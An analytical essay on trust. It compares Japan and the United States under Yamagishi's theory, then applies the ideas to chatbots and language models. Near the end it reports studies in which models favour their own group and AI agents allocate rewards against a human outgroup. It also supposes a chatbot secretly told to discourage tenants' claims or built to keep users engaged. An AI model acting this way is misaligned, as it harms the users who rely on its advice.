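Toshio Yamagishi thought that people throughout a society could come to trust strangers less if they relied on strong guarantees, much like eBay buyers protected by refunds. He developed this idea by comparing Japan with the United States.

### The survey figures

In the decades after the Second World War, large Japanese firms often bought from the same suppliers for many years and kept their employees until retirement. Many observers concluded that the Japanese were unusually trusting, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama counted both Japan and the United States as high-trust societies.

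Yamagishi points out in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* that surveys contradict this picture of Japan. He cites national samples from a study by Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, published in 1982. The World Values Survey and Ipsos' *Interpersonal Trust Around the World* (2022) have more recent figures.

| Statement chosen | Survey | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
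| Most people can be trusted | Institute of Statistical Mathematics, 1982 | 47% | 26% |
| People mostly try to be helpful | Institute of Statistical Mathematics, 1982 | 47% | 19% |
| Most people can be trusted | World Values Survey, 2017 (US) and 2019 (Japan) | 37% | 34% |
| Most people can be trusted | Ipsos, 2022 | 33% | 21% |

Americans score higher in every row, but the gap ranges from 3 to 28 points. If researchers had started from the World Values Survey figures, they might not have seen a puzzle.

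Wording may explain some of this variation. When Pew Research Center (2020) asked Americans whether most people can or cannot be trusted, 58 percent said they can, and in 2025 Pew got 55 percent. Ipsos instead offered the alternative "you can't be too careful in dealing with people", and only 33 percent of Americans chose trust. The gap between the Pew and Ipsos results for Americans is larger than the gap between Americans and Japanese in the Ipsos survey. Many Americans evidently believe both that most people can be trusted and that it is wise to be careful.

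In 2003 Alan Miller and Tomoko Mitamura criticised the standard question for mixing trust with caution. The 1982 question has the same fault, because its alternative answer was that "it's always best to be on your guard". A Japanese respondent could choose that answer without thinking badly of anyone.

Americans also think worse of each other's morals than Japanese people do. According to *Americans most likely to question fellow citizens' morals* (2026), 53 percent of American adults told Pew that their fellow citizens had bad morals and ethics. The United States was the only one of 25 countries where a majority said so. In Japan, a large majority rated their compatriots' morals positively. Perhaps Americans were thinking of their political opponents when they answered. Even so, it is hard to say that Americans simply have a higher opinion of people than the Japanese do.

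### Trust and assurance

In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), Toshio and Midori Yamagishi offered an explanation of the gap. They distinguished trust, an expectation of goodwill, from assurance, an expectation that someone will behave well because his incentives discourage bad behaviour.

Yamagishi illustrated assurance with a Japanese children's rhyme in which anyone who breaks a promise must swallow a thousand needles. If a man had a machine in his throat that released the needles whenever he lied, everyone could believe what he said without having to think he was honest. Hardin, who defines trust as encapsulated interest, would see trust in many cases where Yamagishi sees only assurance, such as the Maghribi merchants' dealings with their agents.

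The Yamagishis also described trust as a bias. Someone with high general trust expects more goodwill from a stranger than the available information supports. They argued that this bias can be useful, because people who are unsure of strangers tend to stay with a proven partner and miss better offers, as the traders in Kollock's experiment did.

Suppose a shopkeeper makes $10 on each order from her old supplier, who never cheats. A new supplier would bring her $16 if he is honest and cost her $20 if he is not. Let *p* be the probability that he is honest. Switching pays when

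16*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 10,

or when *p* is above about 0.83. If new suppliers cut their prices so that an honest one would bring her $30, *p* need only exceed 0.6. A shopkeeper who thinks that 70 percent of strangers are honest would stay with her old supplier in the first case and leave in the second. One who thinks that only half are honest would stay in both cases.

If 80 percent of new suppliers are honest, the shopkeeper who stays in the second case gives up an average of $10 on each order. Like a taxi driver who turns away harmless passengers, she is unlikely to discover her mistake. The Yamagishis therefore thought general trust could help people leave safe but costly relationships. They expected general trust to be higher in the United States, where they thought networks of committed relations played a smaller part than in Japan.

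Yamagishi later argued that people who deal mostly within a closed group get little practice at judging whether a stranger is honest, because they seldom need to. They mainly need to know who is allied with whom. The publisher's summary of his book *Trust* concludes that collectivist societies promote security but destroy trust. "Destroy" seems too strong, since on Yamagishi's own theory such societies may never give people much reason to develop general trust.

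### Evidence for Yamagishi's theory

The Yamagishis gave a questionnaire to 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. According to UBC Sauder's *Trust in People*, the questionnaire had 30 items in six groups: general trust, caution, trust in people one knows, the usefulness of personal relations, the importance of reputation, and the respondent's own honesty. Asking about trust and caution separately avoids the main fault of the standard question.

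Most of the predictions held. Americans reported more trust in people in general, gave more weight to reputation and rated themselves as more honest and fair. Japanese respondents found it more useful to deal with others through personal relations. But the samples did not represent either nation, and Americans may just be more willing to describe themselves and others in flattering terms.

Experiments avoid that problem by observing what people do. *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe) reports two experiments, one in each country. People were more likely to commit to particular partners when they were less sure of being treated honestly, and people with high general trust formed such commitments less often. An earlier experiment in Japan, reported in *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty* (Yamagishi, Watabe and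 colleagues, 1996), found the same two patterns, although a third prediction failed. These results support the link between trust and commitment, but they do not show that Japan's business ties caused its people's lower trust.

*Trust Building via Risk Taking* (2005), by Cook, Yamagishi and colleagues, examined how two people come to trust each other when neither has a reputation and nobody can enforce a promise. One of them has to take a risk first, and Cook and colleagues argue that trust grows through a series of such risks. They had pairs of Japanese and American players decide how many coins to entrust to each other, and separately whether to return the coins they received. A player could start with one coin and risk more if her partner returned it. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow this, because cooperating always exposes a player to a fixed loss.

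American players took more risks than Japanese players. This fits Yamagishi's theory, but the Americans may have just liked risk more, without thinking better of their partners. In related experiments, players who could choose how much to risk cooperated at high rates, sometimes about 95 percent. So starting with small risks seems to help people cooperate when they don't yet trust each other.

Cook and colleagues observe that once two people value their relationship, neither wants to lose it. In Yamagishi's terms, this gives both some assurance. A relationship that begins with trust may therefore depend less on it by the time both partners feel most confident in each other.

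The theory does not imply that Japanese people are less trustworthy. *Commitment-enhancing tools in centipede games* summarises an experiment in which Japanese participants showed more reciprocity and trustworthiness than Western ones, and more trust towards a partner they knew. In *Culture, Identity, and Structure in Social Exchange*, Kuwabara, Willer and colleagues (2007) had Japanese and American participants play a trust game over the internet. The results fitted Yamagishi's account of social structure better than explanations based on culture.

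Some evidence also supports his claim about skill. According to a report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, Yamagishi's experiments found that people with high general trust were more sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness than people with low trust, and predicted more accurately what others would do in a prisoner's dilemma. This counts against the idea that trusting people are gullible. But the skill may produce the trust, since someone who can spot a cheat quickly risks less by expecting the best at first.

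### Fair institutions

The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle argued in 2008 that people trust strangers more where the officials who carry out policy, such as judges, police officers and welfare staff, treat everyone fairly. This is almost the reverse of what we would expect if guarantees made trust unnecessary, since countries with excellent courts and police would then have little trust.

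They argue that people draw conclusions about others from their dealings with officials. A woman who has to bribe a clerk to get a building permit may conclude that if even public officials cheat, other people probably do too. She also sees that her neighbours pay bribes, and she knows that she has paid one herself. If officials were honest, she would have none of these reasons to think badly of people, and she would also know that someone who cheated her would probably be punished.

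Yamagishi and Rothstein could both be right, because they describe different guarantees. A lifelong supplier gives a shopkeeper security only as long as she stays with him, whereas a fair court protects her whichever supplier she chooses. The court therefore makes it less risky to deal with strangers, which gives her more chances to learn how they behave. Zucker described this kind of institution-based trust. A court could replace trust in a single sale while encouraging people to deal with more strangers over a lifetime.

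Countries with better institutions tend to have higher general trust. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, combined five international measures of trust and found an average correlation of 0.37 with the quality of institutions. The correlation was 0.70 for the World Values Survey question, 0.29 for the amount sent in trust games, and 0.14 for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither of the last two was statistically significant at the usual level. Institutions may affect what people say about strangers more than how they treat them.

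Japan does not fit Rothstein and Stolle's theory well. Transparency International's 2024 index rates Japan as less corrupt than the United States, so the quality of institutions cannot explain why Americans report more trust. It could still explain why Danes and Swedes report more trust than people in either country.

Correlations also can't show whether honest officials make citizens trusting or trusting citizens elect honest officials. *Institutional Quality Causes Social Trust*, which Rothstein co-wrote, reports a laboratory experiment on this question that randomly assigned participants to stronger or weaker safeguards against embezzlement before they played a trust game. Participants who had experienced the stronger safeguards trusted more. Suspecting that corruption might succeed was enough to reduce trust, even when participants did not know whether anyone had been corrupt.

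*Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation* (Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean, 2014) found a similar result with 346 people in Italy and Kosovo. The participants played a trust game without enforcement, then a market game under randomly assigned legal institutions, then the trust game again. Those who had traded under better institutions became more trusting and more trustworthy. Trust rose by 7 to 11 percent for each percentage point by which institutions cut the chance of meeting a dishonest trader. This effect could hardly hold over a wide range, since a ten-point reduction would then roughly double trust.

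These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which losing a contract left people less trusting. Perhaps a contract makes one partner's honesty look forced, whereas someone who meets many honest traders in a well-run market concludes that people are honest. Yamagishi could reply that this person mistakes assurance for goodwill, but the participants in Italy and Kosovo also became more trustworthy when nobody was enforcing anything, so their higher trust was not simply a mistake.

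### A disposition learned early

The American political scientist Eric Uslaner thought both accounts put too much weight on experience. In *The Moral Foundations of Trust* (2002), he argued that trust in people in general is a moral value, a belief that one ought to treat strangers as if they were trustworthy. Children learn it mainly from their parents, along with optimism and a sense of control over their lives. People who hold this value do not give it up after being burgled once or dealing with one corrupt official.

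Uslaner's view explains why people's answers to the trust question tend to be fairly stable over several years, and how someone can trust strangers without much evidence about them. But the answers could also be stable because most people keep the same friends, income and government. General trust can also change a good deal within a few decades. Schilke and colleagues report that the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 55 percent in 1960 to 35 percent in 1988. Uslaner attributed much of the decline to rising inequality, which made Americans less optimistic. If he is right, the moral value depends on social conditions.

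Migrants provide a better test because they grew up in one country and live under the institutions of another. Their level of trust should resemble that of people in their country of origin if parents determine it, but should become more like that of their new neighbours if current institutions do.

John Helliwell, Shun Wang and Jinwen Xu compared migrants and native-born people in more than 130 countries, using surveys from 2005 to 2012. They found that migrants' trust mostly reflected the country where they now lived, and that the country they came from mattered about a third as much. Uslaner found that the influence of the country of origin can last for generations, since Americans whose grandparents came from Nordic countries tended to be more trusting than other Americans.

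Both influences therefore matter, and current conditions seem to be the stronger one. However, migrants choose to leave and often choose where to go. If trusting people are more willing to move to a high-trust country, migrants there will seem to have adapted when they were trusting from the start. The comparison also can't show that fair officials change migrants' minds, because migrants' neighbours, employers and incomes change too.

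Aksoy, Eichengreen and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at institutions in *Corruption Exposure, Political Trust, and Immigrants*, using surveys from 38 countries. Immigrants who had experienced more corruption before they moved trusted the political institutions of their new country more, presumably because those institutions looked good by comparison, but they did not trust individuals more. On Rothstein and Stolle's account, one might have expected a favourable view of officials to extend to other people.

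This is evidence that trust in government does not simply spill over into trust in strangers, but much of the theory is consistent with it. Aksoy and colleagues compared people from more and less corrupt countries who now live under the same institutions, so they did not test how those institutions affect the trust of everyone living under them. In *Measuring Trust in Institutions*, Carlsson, Demeke and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between trust in people generally and trust in particular institutions. People may benefit from fair courts without thinking about them, much as Luhmann's confident citizens do.

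### Who "most people" are

All the survey evidence depends on respondents meaning roughly the same thing by "most people". In 2011 Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel checked whether they do, using data from 51 countries. The World Values Survey had also asked people how much they trusted three groups close to them (family, neighbours and people they knew personally) and three others (people they met for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality).

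Respondents probably have a wide circle in mind if answers about "most people" correlate with answers about strangers and foreigners, and a narrow one if they correlate with answers about family and neighbours. Delhey and colleagues found that "most people" mainly meant outsiders in 41 of the 51 countries. But the circle was wider in rich countries and narrower in countries with a Confucian tradition, and adjusting for this changed some countries' rankings a lot.

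Researchers often class Japan with the Confucian countries. If Japanese respondents do think of a narrower circle of people, the usual figures probably overstate their trust, because people generally trust those they know more than strangers. Correcting for this would then widen the gap with the United States.

Lin and Gelfand's more basic complaint is that the question measures a Western kind of trust, which people extend to strangers by default, and that researchers wrongly describe societies that build trust through relationships as lacking it. As evidence, they show that general trust correlates across countries with individualist habits (0.37) and, more weakly, with cultural closeness to the United States (0.16). These correlations don't show that the measure is biased, since people in individualist countries may really be more willing to trust strangers. But Lin and Gelfand are right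 that we can learn little from a low score about how much people trust their friends or business partners.

### From answers to behaviour

A person's answer is also a poor guide to how much he will trust strangers in practice. The economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues surveyed Harvard students and had them play a trust game. Students who said that people can be trusted did not send noticeably more money than the others, but they did return more. The question seems to have measured trustworthiness better than trust. Perhaps people judge strangers partly by themselves, which would also fit the American respondents who rated both themselves and others as more honest.

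Differences between countries may shrink in experiments too. In 2022, Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues combined 1,506 studies of cooperation from 70 societies and found that cooperation varied little between cultures. But most such studies put participants in artificial situations with modest stakes, and many participants are students, who may differ less from country to country than the general population does.

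In 2019 Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd reported a much larger test. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked an employee to deal with it and left. The wallets were transparent cases that held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45. The researchers checked whether the employee wrote to the owner.

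Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15, and employees reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one. Most people, including a group of economists, had predicted that money would make employees less honest. Leaving out the key, which was valuable only to the owner, reduced reporting by about nine percentage points, so many employees seem to have cared about the owner. Cohn and colleagues think employees also disliked seeing themselves as thieves, which would explain why more money made them more honest.

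The overall reporting rate ranged from 14 percent in China to 76 percent in Switzerland. The same four researchers later found that reporting rates tended to be higher in countries where more people say they trust others. Answers about trust therefore seem to be partly accurate about how strangers behave. They may also be useful for comparing countries even though they predict an individual's behaviour poorly, because much of the individual variation cancels out in a national average.

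Critics objected that an honest employee might keep a lost wallet safe until the owner came back instead of sending an email, especially in a country where people seldom use email. Qian Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by handing in 500 wallets in ten Chinese cities and later going back for them. Only about 27 percent of the employees emailed the owner, but the team recovered about 78 percent of the wallets. China's low rank in the original study therefore owed a lot to how its researchers measured honesty. The finding that money increases reporting is more reliable, because it comes from comparing wallets within each country.

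The 40 countries did not include Japan, but the legal scholar Mark West carried out a smaller comparison in 2003. He left 100 mobile phones in Tokyo and 100 in New York, and got back 95 and 77 of them. If the more trusting country were also the more honest one, more phones would have come back in New York. West attributed much of Tokyo's result to Japanese law, which gives finders a right to a reward and lets them claim what the owner does not collect. Finders in Tokyo are also seldom far from a police box where they can hand things in. In Yamagishi's terms, a Tokyo resident who expects to get her phone back may have assurance without thinking that strangers are unusually kind.

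## People and chatbots: history and likeness applied to language models

People now also depend on chatbots, a kind of stranger that, unlike someone who hands in a lost phone in Tokyo, has no neighbours, habits or reputation to lose. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text until they can write plausible text of their own. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day.

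Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her $1,000 deposit, and acts on the answer without seeing a lawyer. If the answer is wrong, she may lose the money. She might trust the chatbot because its earlier answers were good (process-based trust) or because it writes like someone of her own background (characteristic-based trust). Either could increase her trust without necessarily making her trust a reliable chatbot more than an unreliable one. Researchers sometimes fail to separate these two effects. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, point out that scholars use "trustworthiness" both for a quality of an AI system and for what users think of it.

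### Trust that grows with use

Experience seems to make people trust chatbots more. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people wrote with the help of a language model, and their trust in it rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn of the conversation, on a seven-point scale. Their belief in their own ability fell by 0.115 points per turn, though it fell less among people who trusted the model more.

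*Tailored to you* found a similar pattern over repeated sessions. Participants in every version of the experiment came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and to feel closer to it. They also told it more about themselves, although the study cannot show whether they did so because they felt closer.

Some of this growing trust may be justified, since people learn what a chatbot does well and how to phrase their questions. But *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who reported a better understanding of language models trusted it less. These are correlations, and people who already trust ChatGPT probably use it more. Still, if using a chatbot taught people how far to trust it, one would expect frequent users and knowledgeable ones either both to trust it more or both to trust it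 less.

A machine's good conduct builds less trust when its interests seem to compete with the user's. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews experiments in which people cooperated less with partners they believed to be artificial, exploited them more readily and felt less guilty about it. In one of these experiments (Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. *When Trust Collides* (2025) also found that people cooperated at different rates depending on whether the experimenters described their partner as a human, a simple rule-based program or a language model.

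*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust as naïve if it comes only from watching a technology perform reliably, because such trust merely assumes that the future will be like the past. Simmel's farmer makes the same assumption about his field, usually with good results. A chatbot has trouble meeting each of the three conditions that made an agent's record useful to a merchant choosing one: the merchant was still dealing with the same agent, the agent's past conduct predicted his future conduct, and the agent had future business to lose.

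### Who gave the earlier answers

In August 2025 OpenAI switched ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to a new model, GPT-5. Many users protested under the slogan "#keep4o". According to *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), many called GPT-4o a trusted partner or companion and described the change as a loss. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that other users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and arranging their work around them, and complained that the switch had made this effort worthless. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

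These users were like the Ohio farmer whose storekeeper has sold the shop, except that the shop kept its name. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users for a time, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Other changes are harder to notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites a notice that ChatGPT might switch to another model mid-conversation when the topic is sensitive or emotional. A tenant who says she is afraid of losing her home might get her next answer from a model she has never used.

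Suppose versions of a model differ in reliability as much as the careful and careless eBay sellers did. After twenty correct answers from one version, the tenant's risk of a wrong answer falls from 2.9 percent to about 1 percent. If the company then replaces that version with one she knows nothing about, her risk returns to 2.9 percent, but she will go on thinking it is about 1 percent unless someone tells her about the change.

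This overstates the problem, because companies usually build a new model with many of the same methods and test it before release, so the old model's record is still some evidence of how the new one will behave. Nobody has a good way to tell ordinary users how strong that evidence is. Users notice some changes but may misjudge them. Supporters of GPT-4o called its successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes this in its title.

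Copying is less of a problem, and in one way it helps. A merchant learned little about an agent from how the agent's brother behaved, but many people may be using identical copies of a model at once, so each person's experience is evidence for the others. However, the copies may work under different instructions. A property company could tell the copy in its own chatbot to discourage tenants from making claims, and tenants normally can't see such instructions. Identical copies also tend to share the same faults, so asking another copy is a weak check on the first one's answer.

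### What a good record predicts

Even if a company never changed its model, the model's good record would predict only how it answers similar questions. A storekeeper who weighs butter fairly will probably weigh flour fairly too, because people's honesty carries over reasonably well from one matter to another, but a model's competence carries over less predictably. Yasseri and colleagues cite research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others on a "jagged technological frontier", which found that workers who used AI did better than unaided workers on tasks within the system's abilities but worse on tasks beyond them. A tenant who has received twenty good answers about recipes therefore has little reason to expect a good one about deposits.

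The record may also look better than it is. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false statements that read just like true ones. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that users had limited awareness of them. Some participants said they checked a model's output completely but accepted its summaries uncritically. An error that a user misses doesn't show up in the record, just as a problem that an eBay buyer never reports doesn't. So we can't infer from writers' trust rising from turn to turn that the model is giving them good advice.

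When people do notice a mistake, they may react too strongly. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched a statistical forecasting program make errors often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing that the program was more accurate. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites research suggesting that human-like language makes this worse by raising users' expectations, so that a single failure makes them angrier. Experience may therefore lead people to trust a model too much while its errors stay hidden, and too little once they notice one.

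### What a model stands to lose

Unlike a Maghribi agent, a language model neither gains nor loses anything depending on whether the tenant asks it another question. Developers reward and penalise a model's answers during training, which shapes how it behaves afterwards, but the tenant has no such power over it. She can rate an answer as bad, and the company may use her rating to train a later model, but that will not help her recover her deposit.

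The company, however, does have a stake in keeping the tenant as a customer. If she pays $20 a month and would have stayed another three years, the company loses $720 when she leaves, and more if she persuades others to leave. In Hardin's terms, this gives the company a reason to take her interests into account. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that users can influence a company this way, since OpenAI brought the model back for people who paid.

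But the protesters wanted the model they liked, which was not necessarily the most reliable one. "I don't care if your new model is smarter", one wrote. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A company that depends on subscriptions has reason to keep its users satisfied, but this makes its models more accurate only to the extent that users can recognize inaccurate answers. For example, a tenant who follows a chatbot's advice to give up a valid claim may thank it and renew her subscription.

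### Signs without the upbringing

A farmer who trusted a storekeeper from her church could recognise him by his accent, his turns of phrase and his knowledge of the hymns. These signs usually came from a shared upbringing, and an outsider would have needed years to learn them.

A language model can produce such signs without having lived the life that usually produces them. Its training text comes from people of many backgrounds, so it can write like a Catholic from Belfast for one user and like a Protestant for the next. An unreliable model can do this as easily as a reliable one. By Bacharach and Gambetta's test for signs, a familiar style is therefore almost no evidence that the advice on the tenant's deposit is right.

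One could object that a model learns more than a manner of speaking from human text, because the text also records what people expect of each other. A model trained on it can usually tell what "fair wear and tear" means in a lease, or that a friend who says "don't go to any trouble" may still hope for help. Zucker defined trust as a set of shared expectations, and Garfinkel's students caused confusion by violating expectations that chatbots mostly meet. On this view, the tenant and the model have something in common, because both learned from what people said and wrote.

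The objection is partly right. An adviser who misunderstands the question is unreliable, however good his intentions, and a common background makes misunderstandings less likely. But a swindler from the farmer's own village also shares her expectations, and uses them to cheat her. The farmer also counted on the storekeeper's habit of meeting those expectations, and on the people who would punish him if he didn't. A model's training text contains the tricks of dishonest landlords as well as the standards of honest ones. Developers try to make chatbots helpful and honest through further training, but the tenant can't tell from a chatbot's style how well they succeeded.

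A model may have absorbed expectations that differ from the user's. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, note that most widely used AI systems tend to reflect the values of rich Western societies. *Humanizing Machines* gives the example of the word "maybe", which sounds polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans. A model could write fluent Korean and still hedge like an American. Its fluency would then suggest that it shares more with the user than it does, particularly when the user's culture contributed little to the training text.

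### Does a human manner produce trust?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test of whether people's trust in a model depends on how trustworthy it is. Researchers measure how much people trust the model, make it better or worse, and measure again. The more trust rises and falls with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. For example, if people trust a medical program because its screens look professional, they will still trust it even when researchers ruin its predictions.

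An experiment by Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, comes close to such a test. The 115 participants, mostly young, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. They discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show different levels of warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied how well it seemed to understand the user's feelings and how much it seemed to share them. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

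| Quality raised from lowest to highest level | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | not significant |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | not significant | +0.49 |

Competence raised trust the most, without making the chatbot seem significantly more human. A chatbot that seemed to share the user's feelings came across as more human but not more trustworthy. Encouragingly, this suggests that people do not trust a chatbot merely because it resembles them.

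But nearly all the effect of competence, 1.97 points of the 2.31, came between the lowest level and the middle one. Participants easily recognised a bad chatbot but barely distinguished a decent one from a very good one. The researchers also lowered competence by instruction, which may have produced obviously poor answers. The tenant's problem is an answer that looks good but is wrong, and the experiment did not test whether people can detect those. The 0.6 points participants gave for warmth look unwarranted, at least in conversations about biology, since a friendly answer is no more likely to be correct.

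Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a larger study with 3,500 people in ten countries. In its first part, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 68 percent found it somewhat or completely human-like. When the researchers asked why, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 percent the speed of its replies, while fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or warmth. Yet 75 percent had rated it as conscious when prompted to consider the idea. The ratings may exaggerate how much people think about a chatbot's inner life.

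In the second part, 2,400 people in six countries talked to different versions of the chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, replied at varying speeds, used emojis and slang, and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot icon and replied in a neutral, factual way. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and a trust game played for real money. The human-like design did not raise trust everywhere, and the researchers report that a design that increases trust in one country may reduce it in another.

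The paper also states that the human-like design made the chatbot seem more human in every country. But the most human-like version's effect on that rating was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan. Where trust did not rise, the design may have failed to make the chatbot seem human. The study is still good evidence against the common assumption that a human manner always produces trust.

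### Sharing a group with a machine

A human manner makes a chatbot resemble people in general, whereas a Belfast driver looked for a more specific likeness, a shared religion. Some experiments have tested whether people trust machines more when told they are in the same group. In 1996 Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. The researchers told some participants that they were on the same team as the computer, and some that their success depended on the computer's. Sharing a team name had no effect. Participants who thought they would succeed or fail with the computer found it more similar to themselves, judged its information better and followed its suggestions more.

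A stronger sign of group membership may be enough by itself to increase cooperation. In 2019 Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada reported that American and Japanese participants cooperated less with machines than with people, but that giving the machine a face of the participant's own ethnicity reduced this bias. The likeness increased cooperation even though it was not evidence of anything about the machine, which has no ethnicity and whose face a designer can change in a minute.

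People trusted others like themselves partly because they expected members of their own group to treat them better, as the students in Foddy's experiment did. So it matters whether language models favour their own group and whom they count as a member. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a model in one sentence that it belonged to Group Blue, or that it was an AI assistant among AI assistants and humans. Other participants, all from its own group or all from the other, then agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers measured how much the labels changed the model's tendency to conform, and found that models gave more weight to their own group. Swapping the colours made almost no difference to the results.

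*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tested whether 64 AI agents would favour their own group when doing so harmed another. The agents divided rewards between members of the two groups, and in one version the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. In some choices, a gain of 2 for an agent's own group meant a loss of 4 for the other, while in others a gain of 4 meant a loss of 2. The paper describes the resulting bias as "belief-dependent".

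If models have picked up group loyalty from human text, it may not benefit a user, because the model may treat her as an outsider. Even if the model counted her as a member, that would be a weak basis for trust, because a single sentence gave these models a new group. The farmer's storekeeper could not have become a Catholic so easily.

### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think that users who say they trust a chatbot misunderstand what trust is. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, people trust someone if they predict that he will do what they are counting on him to do. The affective account adds that he must act out of goodwill towards them. On the normative account, he must recognise an obligation to them and be someone they can appropriately blame if he breaks it. Ryan argues that AI satisfies only the rational account,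 and that this account describes reliance rather than trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about systems that help doctors make decisions.

One of Ryan's examples is a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears the law. His female staff can rely on him, but if they know his motive they do not trust him, and he could disappoint them without betraying them. Baier's distinction between reliance and trust, which Ryan uses here, is reasonable. But if Ryan is right, a Maghribi merchant who counted on his agent's fear of losing business was also only relying on him, and so is an eBay buyer who counts on a seller's fear of bad ratings. The argument therefore distinguishes chatbots from friends more clearly than it distinguishes them from many of the strangers people deal with.

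Ryan also argues that AI can't have goodwill because it feels nothing and only displays reactions that programmers defined in advance. He restricts his argument to narrow AI, systems that perform specific tasks. Language models perform a wide range of tasks, and nobody writes their replies beforehand, so neither description fits them well. That doesn't show that they feel anything. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry about your deposit" gives little evidence of sympathy, because its training text is full of such phrases.

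The reactions of users who lost GPT-4o are mixed evidence on whether people can feel betrayed by software. Much of their anger was directed at OpenAI for taking the model away, which fits Ryan's view that people can trust a company and rely on its products. But some also complained about GPT-5 itself as they might about a rude colleague, accusing it of "deflecting blame" and making demands. Ryan would say that these users had misplaced their feelings, and he may be right. If feelings can be misplaced, though, people's reactions can't settle whether software can be trusted, so the absence of betrayal in ordinary dealings with computers isn't strong evidence for his view either.

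His most practical argument is that calling an AI system trustworthy may make it easier for its makers to blame the system when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that using it is a mistake.

Jacovi and colleagues try to keep the word "trust" while avoiding the danger. In their account, a person trusts an AI model if she believes it can keep to a certain "contract" and makes herself vulnerable to what it does. The contract, which they insist must be explicit, might be that the model answers accurately or does not discriminate by race. They think the term "contract" implies that the developer is obliged to carry it out. They use "reliance" only when the user attributes no human-like intent to the machine.

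Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance by what the trustee is like, while Jacovi and colleagues distinguish them by what the trustor believes. On the latter view, if two tenants follow the same chatbot's advice and only one thinks of it as having intentions, only she trusts it. This seems an odd distinction, since people's trust in Kadambi's experiment rose with the chatbot's competence even though it seemed no more human to them.

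A more serious problem is that Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract. A capable surgeon who is sometimes careless is not trustworthy, and a model may also be capable of answering correctly but not do so reliably. The philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion avoid this problem. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, which does not require goodwill. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from the purpose its designers gave it and from functions it acquired through a history of successful performance.

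This account makes sense of the idea that a chatbot ought to give correct advice even if it doesn't care about the tenant. But the chatbot's obligations then depend heavily on what its designers wanted. If they built it to keep people talking, it could fully meet that obligation while giving a lonely user bad advice. A system can therefore be trustworthy in this sense to its maker but not to its user, unless something besides the maker's purpose helps determine its obligations.

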